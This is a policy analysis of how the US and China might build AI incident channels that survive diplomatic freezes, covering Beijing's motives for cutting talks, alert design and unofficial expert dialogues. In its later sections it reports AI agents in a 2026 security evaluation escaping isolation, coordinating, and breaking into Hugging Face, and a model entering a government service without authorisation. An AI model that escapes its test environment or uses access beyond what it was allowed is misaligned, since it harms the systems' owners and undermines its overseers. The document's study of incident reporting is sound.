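Beijing also objects to safety arrangements on principle. Freeman and McFarland call this objection "seatbelts for speeders", meaning that a driver who feels protected drives faster. The argument developed around American ships and aircraft operating near China, and it has five steps.

1. The danger of an accident comes from the American military presence near China. Chinese forces seldom operate near the United States.
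2. Fear of an accident restrains American commanders and politicians.
3. Safety rules and hotlines make accidents less likely or easier to contain, which reduces that fear.
4. American forces then come more often or behave more boldly, and the agreed rules make their presence look legitimate.
5. China loses more from this than it gains from safer encounters.

It follows that China should keep such arrangements weak, or at least unreliable. A Chinese analyst told Crisis Group, "Don't come, and then it will be safe." Qin also used the driving image, saying that if the United States kept speeding down the wrong path, "no amount of guardrails can prevent derailing". He suspected that by "guardrails" Washington meant that China should not respond when provoked.

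American officials reject the first step. They say that international law permits their operations and that the danger comes from unsafe manoeuvres by Chinese pilots and captains. American experts told Crisis Group that the two militaries created the MMCA to discuss safety apart from their larger differences. Washington can also point to its hotline with Moscow, which the two governments used dozens of times during the Cold War.

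The fourth step is partly a factual claim, and the evidence for it is thin. Crisis Group counted a record 13 US Navy transits of the Taiwan Strait in 2020 and 12 in 2021. Safety talks were going badly in those years, and in December 2020 the PLA failed to turn up for an MMCA meeting after a dispute about its agenda. If confidence in safety arrangements drove American operations, there should have been fewer transits when the arrangements were weak. Two years can't settle the matter, since better talks might have led to even more transits, but American policy towards Taiwan is a simpler explanation for the numbers.

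The claim about legitimacy is harder to answer. Even if hotlines don't lead to more patrols, China would partly accept the patrols as normal by agreeing on rules for them. That would hurt it politically, whatever the accident statistics show.

The argument fits AI less well than it fits encounters at sea, where one country does most of the approaching. A Chinese laboratory might cause the first serious AI incident, and an accident in either country could harm both. Still, Beijing could easily adapt the argument. Trump accepted the alert system but was wary of new guardrails, which a suspicious Chinese official would see as wanting protection from accidents while refusing to limit the behavior that causes them.

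American advocates of the talks can also make Chinese officials suspicious of them. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, argued in July that the talks would help Washington learn how to "exploit" Chinese vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese security officials a reason to think they would lose little by ending the talks.

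### A rule for predicting cuts

These motives fit into a simple rule. A side cuts a channel when

**S + L > F + R**

S is the value of the signal the cut sends, and L is the leverage it brings. F is the function the side loses while the channel is closed, and R is the difficulty of restarting it. Each government makes this calculation from its own beliefs, and nobody outside can put numbers on the terms, so the rule is useful mainly for comparing designs.

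Beijing's leverage depends on how much Washington needs the channel, so Beijing is most tempted to cut a service that is vital to the Americans and of little use to the Chinese. F can also be negative. If Chinese leaders believe the seatbelt argument, they gain from closing a military safety channel even before they count the value of the signal.

In August 2022, Beijing cut climate talks with Washington but went ahead with the agreement on audit inspections. The climate talks were well known, so suspending them was a highly visible signal. Washington had appointed a special envoy for them and publicly tried to keep them separate from other disputes, which gave Beijing more leverage. China could run its own climate policy without the talks for a few months. Restarting them also looked easy, because the envoy, John Kerry, had unusually cordial relations with Beijing.

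Beijing signed the audit agreement, which was different in almost every respect. Few people outside finance followed the subject, so a refusal would have been a weak signal. China would also have lost a great deal by refusing, because its companies' US listings depended on the agreement and reopening talks would not by itself have restored a lost listing.

The same channel can also be more useful at some times than at others. In the autumn of 2020, Chinese officials feared that Trump would attack Chinese outposts in the South China Sea before the American election. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, used the Defense Telephone Link to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Beijing took the call because it badly wanted to know American intentions. It refused Austin during the balloon dispute because it had little to learn from him and saw some advantage in refusing. For AI, this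 suggests that Beijing is more likely to answer a warning about a danger it already fears than a request to calm down.

Anyone can make the rule fit a past case by choosing the values afterwards, and both comparisons could have this flaw. A fairer test is to apply the rule to a channel before the next crisis and then see whether the channel is cut.

### Five criteria for a design

Five features should help a channel survive. The table shows how each feature affects the rule and how well the two AI commitments of September 2026 do on each.

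| Criterion | Effect on the rule | The September 2026 commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Low publicity | Weaker signal | Poor: announced at a state visit |
| Clear benefit to both sides | More function lost by whoever cuts | Unclear: neither side has defined an incident |
| Owner outside the defence ministry | Weaker signal | Good: economic officials began the work |
| Modest label | Weaker signal | Mixed: "AI Dialogue" in Beijing, "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in Washington |
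| Cheap resumption | Shorter freezes, but a lower cost of cutting | Poor: no fixed calendar |

The best precedent for a low-publicity channel dates from the 1950s, when American and Chinese diplomats met regularly even though their governments did not recognise each other and Eisenhower was threatening China with nuclear weapons. Freeman and McFarland concede that the talks may have been little more than "structured shouting matches", but report that they are credited with lowering the risk of war at several points. The talks broke off in December 1957, after Washington tried to send a lower-ranking envoy. They resumed in Warsaw the following September, during a crisis over islands that Taiwan held, and few channels since have reopened because of a Taiwan crisis.

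Officials in a democracy may have to defend quiet contacts publicly, as Milley did in 2021 after his calls to Beijing became public. A sensible compromise is to tell Congress that a channel exists and who runs it, but leave individual meetings unannounced.

Whether a channel benefits both sides matters more than its total benefit, because of the leverage problem. Chinese experts complained to Crisis Group that maritime safety rules mostly protect American operations. An AI incident channel could draw the same complaint if it mainly carried American questions about Chinese laboratories. The channel should also give Beijing warnings it could not easily get elsewhere, such as news of a dangerous flaw in an American model that Chinese companies use.

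Beijing cut military talks and spared economic ones, but this is weak evidence that putting a civilian department in charge protects a channel. Swaine (2022), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, recommends crisis channels between senior civilian officials, along with a private one between trusted retired officials. But civilian departments also ran the talks on climate, drugs and migration that Beijing suspended in 2022. Economic talks probably survive because China needs what they provide, and moving AI talks to the Treasury would not make China need them in the same way.

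The case for a modest label is the weakest of the five. A grand name makes a cut more newsworthy, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* already compared the incident channel to a nuclear hotline in its headline. But no freeze on record clearly happened because of a channel's name. The criterion is still worth following because it has no downside.

Making a channel easier to reopen also means that a government loses less by closing it. This trade-off is probably worth making for a regular dialogue. If easy restarts doubled the number of freezes but cut their average length from twelve months to three, the talks would lose half as much time. But an accident could happen during even a week's closure of an incident line, so that line has to be useful enough to both sides that neither wants to close it.

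Washington can also reduce what Beijing gains from cutting a channel, without making the channel difficult to restart, by refusing to make concessions for reopening it. Freeman and McFarland show that China regularly negotiates new crisis mechanisms after a crisis has passed, because the negotiations help to repair relations. If Washington gives something in return for reopening a channel, Beijing gains twice from the freeze, first from the signal it sends and then from the concession.

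### Closures on the American side

Washington also stops talks to make a point. In February 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing shortly before he was due to leave, after a Chinese balloon appeared over the United States. American officials said conditions were not right for the visit. Days later, the Chinese defence ministry made much the same point in its remark about the "proper atmosphere". Blinken reached Beijing in June, more than four months late.

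His decision fits the rule. Politicians of both parties were furious, so going would have done political damage at home, while a delay of a few months did little obvious harm. An American president could face a similar choice over AI if, for example, investigators traced a major cyberattack to a Chinese model a week before a session of the AI Dialogue.

Other American limits are permanent. A 1999 defence law bars the Pentagon from exchanges with the PLA that would create a security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of twelve subjects, including nuclear operations, surveillance and other advanced capabilities. It exempts search and rescue and humanitarian work. The law does not mention AI, but lawyers could plausibly count military AI as an advanced capability, and a cautious officer would ask them before saying much about it.

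The Wolf Amendment, which Representative Frank Wolf added to a spending law in 2011 and Congress has renewed since, goes further. It forbids NASA to spend money on bilateral cooperation with China unless Congress authorises it or NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the activity carries no risk of leaking sensitive technology. NASA must send Congress the certification 30 days in advance. The amendment has not stopped all contact. In early 2021, NASA obtained orbital data for a Chinese spacecraft at Mars to check for possible collisions.

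The amendment also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which matters for AI because the office helps shape American AI policy. In October 2011 Congress's auditors found that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials, although the Justice Department had already advised that Congress could not constitutionally restrict diplomacy in this way. This legal dispute makes the office a poor place for an incident line, as does the amendment's requirement of 30 days' notice, which nobody can give in an emergency.

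### Is protection a good idea?

A channel that survives every crisis has drawbacks, and an American opponent might first object that it could encourage coercion. If Chinese forces surround Taiwan and the AI talks go ahead as scheduled the next day, Beijing learns that it can threaten the island without losing the talks. Washington would also have given up one way to protest.

The United States kept a safety line open to Russia while arming Ukraine and imposing sanctions. In February 2023, a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the White House told Moscow that Biden was about to visit Kyiv, The Christian Science Monitor reported. It could do this without easing the pressure because Moscow gained no prestige from a private warning and both governments wanted to avoid an accident. The same reasoning would apply to a message about an AI system that had escaped control, but not to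 a highly publicized dialogue between senior officials, which can itself be a reward.

The danger that the talks themselves become a bargaining chip is more serious, and the events of 2026 give some support to this concern. China reportedly threatened to cancel the September summit over arms sales, and holding it before the midterm elections was very important to Trump, according to the Kyodo News report in The Straits Times. In August, American hawks had pressed him to approve the $14 billion arms package before Xi came, according to The Star's *US hawks push Trump on multibillion-dollar Taiwan arms deal* (2026). Observers cited in the same article thought he might be miscalculating if he tried to use the package to pressure Beijing. Trump held back the arms, and the summit produced the AI commitments. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his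 hand* (2026) judged that Trump had gained little from his three meetings with Xi that year.

None of this proves that Washington traded weapons for AI talks, since tariffs and the war with Iran were also at stake and Trump wanted the summit for its own sake. But if an American president comes to value the AI Dialogue as an achievement, Beijing can threaten to withdraw from it whenever an arms sale is due. The best defence is for Washington to decide on Taiwan arms sales independently of the AI talks and accept in advance that Beijing may cancel a session or two. That would be hard for Trump, who has called the arms a negotiating chip.

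Beijing has its own reason to dislike protected talks, since each one leaves it with less to withhold over Taiwan. Wang refused to treat climate separately in 2021, so Beijing would probably also reject a public American demand to keep all AI contacts out of politics. A narrower request, that Beijing keep answering warnings about accidents that could hurt China, has a better chance. Beijing could still suspend the AI Dialogue in protest, as Washington might too.

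## Deciding what has to keep working

The first step in designing these channels is to separate the functions that "talks on AI risk" combine and ask how long each could stop without lasting harm. If Beijing suspended a yearly exchange on AI policy for six months, officials could make up most of the lost ground later. But if a runaway AI system were spreading through Chinese power companies, six hours without contact could do permanent damage.

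| Function | Tolerable delay | Who holds the information | Sensitivity | Cost of a six-month freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of an incident | Hours | The developer or the victim, often before any government | Moderate, since the flaw may still be open | Nothing in a quiet half-year, possibly irreparable harm in a bad one |
| Clarifying whether an act was ordered, accidental or the work of a runaway system | Hours to days | Military commands, intelligence agencies, the developer | Very high | Retaliation for an attack that nobody ordered |
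| Exchanging testing practice | Months | Laboratories and government testing bodies | Low for methods, high for results | New models without comparable tests |
| Negotiating rules | Years | Governments | High for negotiating positions | Delay, mostly recoverable |

These delays are rough judgements, and the one for clarification is the easiest to dispute. American and Chinese experts warned in September 2026 that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government could have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). No line is likely to work that fast, given how long Beijing can take to decide how to respond.

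What happens in the first minutes therefore depends on what each government has decided beforehand. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. If both governments followed this rule, the victim of a sudden intrusion would have more reason to suspect a malfunction and to spend some hours investigating, when a line between the capitals would be useful.

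Trump and Xi may have moved towards a rule of this kind in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account of the meeting includes no such agreement.

A mistake about who ordered an attack could be catastrophic. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that an intrusion might reach networks that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. She adds that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests Washington might respond to some non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons.

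Losing the exchanges on testing would do slower harm. Laboratories publish many of their methods, and scientists could keep discussing them. Test results are more sensitive because they reveal what a model can do and where its safeguards fail. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with technical information that gives away no sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Companies release new models every few months, so after half a year without contact, the two governments might receive an alert about a model and disagree about how dangerous it was.

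Negotiations over rules can wait longest and are also the most likely to be frozen, given how often Beijing has broken off arms-control talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants AI safety agreements that put some constraints on development in both countries. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises this as treating a dialogue on reducing risk like an arms-control negotiation. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, also takes a more modest view of the September agreements, calling them confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding between rivals. If different officials handled the rules and the warnings, Washington could pursue McGuire's aim without making the warnings depend on it.

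The warnings do depend on slower work in one respect, because both sides have to agree on what the terms in an alert mean. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would have one standing body agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. That would keep the work together, but a government that suspended the body might suspend the notifications with it. It would be safer to finish the definitions and message forms early and give them to duty offices that could keep using them after the talks stopped.

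### What Bessent wants from the incident channel

Bessent has described the AI incident channel several times, and his descriptions differ. The system he proposed in September was for incidents that threaten national security. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, it did not cover export controls on chips, which removed one obvious cause of deadlock.

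In an interview with Axios in early October, he said his talks with He Lifeng had covered uncontrolled AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) and people outside any government who might use AI for cyber or biological attacks. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that he still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. Both governments had announced the channel a week earlier, so they seem to have agreed to have one before deciding how it would work.

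By 10 November, Bessent was describing a direct channel through which either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving "its models" (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)). In September, whether an incident counted had depended on its effect, but the November wording seems to make it depend on whose model was involved. This could leave a gap. Suppose criminals download a Chinese open model, modify it and use it to attack American hospitals. The Americans would probably know first, but the model would be Chinese, so neither government would clearly be responsible for sending an alert.

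Bessent told Axios that many Chinese open models were 80% or 90% as powerful as American models and came without guardrails. He also mentioned an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. In that case, an American company was better placed than Beijing to notice the problem. The channel should therefore cover incidents that either side discovers, whoever built the model.

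Chinese expectations are harder to establish. A report on the November speech from the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网), *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), calls the line a 风险通报渠道, or "risk notification channel". A risk can exist before anything has gone wrong, so this phrase is broader than "incident channel". But it is only a journalist's paraphrase and may not reflect Beijing's view.

A week after the speech, EconoTimes found that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel, what would qualify as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent's reported remarks after Shenzhen did not supply these details.

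### Choices in the design of an alert

Proposals for such a line date back at least to June 2024, when *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) drew on historical models. A common model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, created under a 1987 US–Soviet agreement. The American and Russian centres work around the clock and exchange short, fixed-format messages, mainly about arms-control treaties. Designing an AI version would require the following choices.

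| Element | Main options | Suggested choice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious harm; a threat to national security; a chance that the other side will suffer harm or suspect an attack | The last, with a lower level for useful but less urgent news |
| Message fields | A full technical report; a short form | A short form first, details later |
| Authentication | Codes on one line; confirmation by a second route | Both |
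| Language | The sender's; the recipient's; a fixed bilingual form | A bilingual form, with free text in the sender's language |
| Acknowledgement | No deadline; 48 hours; about an hour | A receipt within an hour, a fuller answer when ready |
| Fault | No provision; a standing clause | A clause that neither an alert nor a receipt admits fault |
| Secrets | Clearance case by case; a list of exclusions | A list, so that the duty officer need not wait for lawyers |

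The most detailed public design is Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. It defines an incident as a malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. Another proposal, *Incident reporting*, includes the disruption of critical infrastructure for more than an hour. A measurable threshold like this is easier to apply, but an AI system could enter a military network and provoke a crisis without disrupting anything. The suggested trigger therefore includes the chance that the other side will suspect an attack.

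Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts and exclude discussion of who was to blame. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who took part in the same dialogue as Sisson, proposes a military hotline on which one government could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The two ideas are compatible if senders may describe their own side's actions but not accuse the recipient. A single form could then be used for both warnings and initial clarification, with accusations sent through embassies.

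*Incident reporting* lists what a message should contain, including the nature of the failure, whether the developer has contained it, its impact, the planned follow-up and a model card, which describes a model's abilities and limits. Requiring the model card in a first message would be a mistake. A company would hesitate to describe an unreleased model to a rival government, and arguing over what to disclose could use up the hours when a warning is most useful. Elmgren and Koh suggest building a template from existing frameworks for recording AI incidents, such as one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These frameworks are a good source of shared terms but are too long for an emergency.

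Authentication needs more care than it did for older hotlines, because AI can imitate an official's voice and writing. An incident might also disable the network that carries the warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's CATALINK project aims to prevent conflict by building a communications system resilient enough for a crisis. A cheaper precaution would be to have the embassy deliver a short code that matches the message.

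Translation can also delay communication. RSIS's *A Crisis in Communication* traces American faith in hotlines to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when leaders had to wait for staff to decode and translate messages. A bilingual form would avoid most of this delay, but the two sides would first have to agree on its terms. For example, "incident" can be translated as 事件, a neutral word for an event, or 事故, which means an accident and more strongly suggests negligence.

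An AI line would have to improve on existing arrangements most in its acknowledgement deadline. Elmgren and Koh say the Defense Telephone Link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. *Incident reporting* would also allow 48 hours to report an incident, and an AI agent could have copied itself across many networks by then. A former Pentagon adviser told Fortune (2023) that when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in March 2009, the Americans called and "it just rang". The two militaries spoke about 24 hours later.

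A duty officer in Beijing could confirm receipt much faster if the confirmation meant only that the message had arrived. Regular practice would also make silence easier to interpret. If an office answered every weekly test and then ignored an alert, it had probably been ordered not to reply. Elmgren and Koh want routine exchanges for this reason, and Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology argue that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. In *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), Steve Kelly describes his trip to China in the spring to discuss loss of control.

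A clause on fault would reassure governments more than companies. *Incident reporting* recommends a system that is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, but the two governments cannot promise on their own that a court will ignore what a company told either government. The company would need protection in domestic law, at least for the contents of the alert, or its lawyers would have good reason to delay the report.

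The list of secrets to share should exclude model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), classified detection methods and instructions for exploiting a flaw that has not been fixed. A full description of the flaw would help the recipient protect itself, but the recipient's hackers could also use it. Sending a temporary defence without the method of attack is usually a tolerable compromise.

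Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end of the line with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI laboratories. Their counterparts would be China's foreign ministry and its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. This would pair diplomats who know how to send a notice with specialists who can understand it. It would also move the line away from the trade officials who negotiated it. AsiaOne reports that the foreign ministry's arms-control department handles AI. Beijing has often suspended that department's talks with Washington, so the internet regulator might be a safer lead, with the foreign ministry receiving copies.

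None of this would help if the governments did not know about the incident. Al-Sayed points out that the nuclear centres handle notices about governments' own actions, whereas private companies hold most of the information about advanced AI. American companies are under little obligation to share it, and she notes that some recent hacking incidents came to light only because companies reported themselves. Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting within each country is underdeveloped but argue that waiting for it to mature would take too long. They are probably right, since negotiating the channel could give each government a reason to improve its reporting.

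### An alert for the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with each other and about 700 had joined the attack. The AI incident channel did not exist yet. If it had, an American duty officer could have sent a message like this once the company told the government.

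| Field | Hypothetical text |
|---|---|
| Type | First notice of an AI incident. This is not a test. |
| Times | Start of the incident, if known; time when the US government learned of it |
| Event | During a security test at a US company, AI agents left their test environment and entered the computers of Hugging Face without permission. |
| Origin | The US government did not order this. We have no sign so far that any person did. The investigation continues. |
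| Containment | The company is stopping the agents. We cannot yet confirm that all of them have stopped. |
| Effects in China | We know of none. Chinese developers use this platform. |
| Suggested action | Replace access keys for the platform and check recent downloads. Technical signs of the intrusion follow in a separate file. |
| Next message | Within 12 hours, even if we have nothing new |
| Standing terms | This notice admits no fault. Please confirm receipt. We need no other reply. |

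The draft names Hugging Face because its users would have to act, but it leaves out OpenAI, the number of agents and the way they escaped. A recipient would not need these details in the first hours, and the method of escape could help an attacker. The promise of a follow-up message matters because without one Beijing would have to guess whether the danger had passed.

The incident might not have met the published thresholds. It is hard to argue that the incident endangered life or called for a large-scale response, as Elmgren and Koh's definition requires, and the platform is not infrastructure like a power grid. An official could also have doubted whether it affected national security in Bessent's sense. Yet Chinese companies publish models on Hugging Face and would have wanted to know quickly whether someone had tampered with them. Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers of use, based partly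 on an industry distinction between sharing information and reporting incidents. A lower tier might have covered this case.

The line would also have depended on OpenAI telling Washington quickly. Another of its incidents shows how easily a foreign government can be involved. According to OpenAI, EconoTimes reported, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If a model had entered a Chinese health ministry's system in the same way, Chinese investigators might have discovered the intrusion and traced it to the United States before anyone in Washington knew about it.

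Legal risk could slow such a report. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A company expecting such a lawsuit would hesitate to write "we cannot yet confirm" to any government.

### The same alert during a blockade exercise

Now suppose the alert arrives while Chinese ships and aircraft are rehearsing a blockade of Taiwan and American forces are watching them. Chinese officials would have reason to doubt almost every line. If Washington were preparing a cyberattack, it might well claim in advance that some AI agents had escaped from a company. The advice to check downloads could be meant to distract Chinese network defenders. Even the file of technical signs might look like a trap, since someone in Beijing would have to open it.

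Beijing would find it especially hard to accept the statement that nobody ordered the intrusion, because it could not verify that claim. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle", citing AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran. His ministry would be unlikely to start by assuming an accident. But leaving the statement out would be worse, because Chinese readers would notice that Washington had not denied responsibility.

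The alert would work better if Chinese engineers could use it without trusting the sender. They could search their own logs for the signs of intrusion and check whether Hugging Face had warned its other users. Plain text would be safer than a file. Beijing would lose very little by searching even if nothing matched, and a match would show that the alert was useful.

American officials would also have to resist adding to the technical notice. Someone in the White House would probably want a sentence urging restraint around Taiwan, which would turn the notice into the kind of appeal that Beijing refuses to answer during a crisis. The form should have no field for such remarks. It should look like part of emergency management, a subject on which Beijing already has plans. Elmgren and Koh note that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and epidemics.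 Xi himself called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI at a forum in 2026, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

Past use of the channel would probably matter more than a notice's wording. If Beijing had received a dozen routine notices over the previous year and found them accurate, an officer could treat a notice sent during an exercise as routine too, whereas a first real message sent then would look like part of the confrontation. This is a reason to set a low threshold for sending notices in calm periods, even if some are trivial.

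Either government could still abuse the line by falsely reporting an accident to cover a real attack. An alert should therefore never oblige the recipient to lower its defences or accept the sender's explanation. If a government lied once, its next warning would be worthless even if it were true, but that would do little to restrain leaders who had already decided on war.

Washington would be just as suspicious if the roles were reversed. If Beijing reported during the exercise that AI agents from a Chinese laboratory had escaped and entered American port systems, many American officials would see the report as cover for the start of an invasion. They too would need details that their own engineers could check, and the American duty officer would need permission to confirm receipt before the White House decided what to believe.

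## Using scientists and Track 1.5 dialogues

Chinese scholars and scientists may still be able to meet Americans when Beijing tells its officials to stop, because nobody in an unofficial dialogue speaks for a government. Such talks are too slow to carry an alert, but they are better suited to work on testing and definitions. They also leave each side with a few people who know their counterparts and understand the technology. Unofficial talks are only partly protected from political crises, although organisers often say they survive them.

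### How an unofficial dialogue works

Most dialogues start with two institutions, usually an American think tank and a Chinese university centre or association. They agree on a subject and raise money, and each picks a delegation of former officials, retired officers, scholars or engineers. The delegations meet for a few days, perhaps twice a year. Afterwards each delegation briefs its own government, and the institutions publish whatever both can accept. Track 1.5 dialogues work the same way, except that some serving officials also take part.

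Under the usual ground rule, nobody may report who said what, but the group can still publish results. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing that October, where former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and companies discussed semiconductors and other subjects. It was released with a list of the delegates but doesn't show who gave way.

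David Edelman, a former American official, has spent seven years in one of the AI dialogues. In Brookings' podcast transcript *From Geneva* (2026), he says that officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies, so they rely on outsiders to explore where the two countries' policies might overlap. Officials can then adopt the ideas or walk away with "total deniability".

American participants mostly pass findings to officials through personal contacts. Colin Kahl, who led the US delegation in the same dialogue, had been the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, as he told a Brookings (2025) event. Chinese participants are often closer to the state. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) names three people who have gained influence through China's AI safety association: Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's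 highest prize; and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to China's cabinet. People like these can take ideas to decision-makers and can also tell them that a dialogue is making no progress, as Kulacki thinks Chinese nuclear experts did before Beijing halted the official arms-control talks in 2024.

Governments can also use unofficial talks to send messages that would be awkward to deliver officially. When American and Chinese experts discussed nuclear weapons in Shanghai in March 2024, the Americans worried that China might threaten to use them if it was losing a war over Taiwan. According to David Santoro, the American organiser, the Chinese delegates answered that they were "absolutely convinced" China could win without nuclear weapons (Reuters, in Taipei Times, 2024). Beijing's declared policy already rules out using nuclear weapons first, but the delegates gave a reason to believe that policy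 which a Chinese diplomat could hardly have offered. Washington could not rely on their remark, though, because Beijing was free to disown it.

A published article can serve a similar purpose. Three weeks before the September 2026 summit, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, set out an agenda in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. The Chinese text suggests identifying kinds of critical infrastructure to protect and drawing up a voluntary "negative list" of unacceptable AI cyber activities. Chinese officials may have wanted to see how Americans would react, or Xiao may have been giving only her own opinion. This ambiguity makes an article a safe way to raise an idea, though it leaves American readers unsure whether the idea has official support.

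### The main AI dialogues

The table covers the two best-known dialogues and three others that show different ways of organising one.

| Subject | Conveners | Meetings | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and national security | Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS | 14 rounds from October 2019 to mid-2026 | Three reports on terminology; papers by members of both delegations |
| Extreme risks from AI | Safe AI Forum | Oxford 2023, Beijing and Venice 2024, Shanghai 2025 | A public statement from each meeting |
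| Digital economy | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund | Eighth round in Beijing, October 2025 | A written consensus |
| AI and international security, with Europeans | CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | Four meetings in 2024 and 2025 | A published summary |
| Biosecurity | NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association | Continuing contacts | A joint statement in 2026 |

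Brookings and Tsinghua run the dialogue closest in subject to the government talks. Two private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the delegations to meet in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds of the dialogue in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection from the Tsinghua side. They list loss of control, cyber threats and biological risks among the subjects that American and Chinese experts have discussed in talks of this kind.

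The dialogue's work on terminology may be its most useful product for an incident line, because specialists can define the terms an alert needs without committing anyone. Members of both delegations also publish proposals side by side. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by Sisson, introduces one such set.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) involve scientists more than security experts. Yao and two of the best-known Western AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have signed IDAIS statements. Participants at the 2024 Beijing meeting proposed red lines for AI development, including a ban on systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. The latest meeting listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* was held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 and dealt with misalignment,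 the danger that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. The article credits Pugwash with influencing several arms treaties, and the conference shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. That influence took years to appear, however, and depended on governments that had decided to negotiate. Chinese scientists' signatures can make an IDAIS warning more credible in Beijing. But signatories have no duty to answer one another between meetings, so a statement does not provide a channel.

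Several other dialogues were active in 2026. Singer (2026), a specialist on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, convenes talks between American and Chinese experts. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) covers the Chinese–European series. In their joint biosecurity statement, NTI (2026), an American organisation working on nuclear and biological threats, and the Chinese association call for joint training and continued dialogue. In August the New York-based Asia Society and the Communist Party's International Department held their third Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing, according to 人民網日本語版's *中米1.5トラック対話開催、実務協力の強化に期待* (2026). The dialogue covered practical cooperation in general rather than AI.

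It is hard to tell how much these talks have influenced the governments. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* says that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue helped lay the groundwork for the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. But Ryan Hass, a former White House official who takes part in the dialogue, calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" in the podcast, because the two governments arrived with different agendas despite almost five years of unofficial discussion. The experts may have helped persuade both governments to meet, but they could not do the officials' preparation for them.

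Participants may also be too hopeful about what governments will accept. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people involved in unofficial AI talks to rate twelve topics for a government dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The people involved in unofficial talks were more optimistic about nearly every topic. Kimmel, a former diplomat, found most of his respondents through professional contacts, so the numbers mean little. The difference still seems believable, because people who have watched official talks fail would expect less of the next ones.

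### What happened after August 2022 and July 2024

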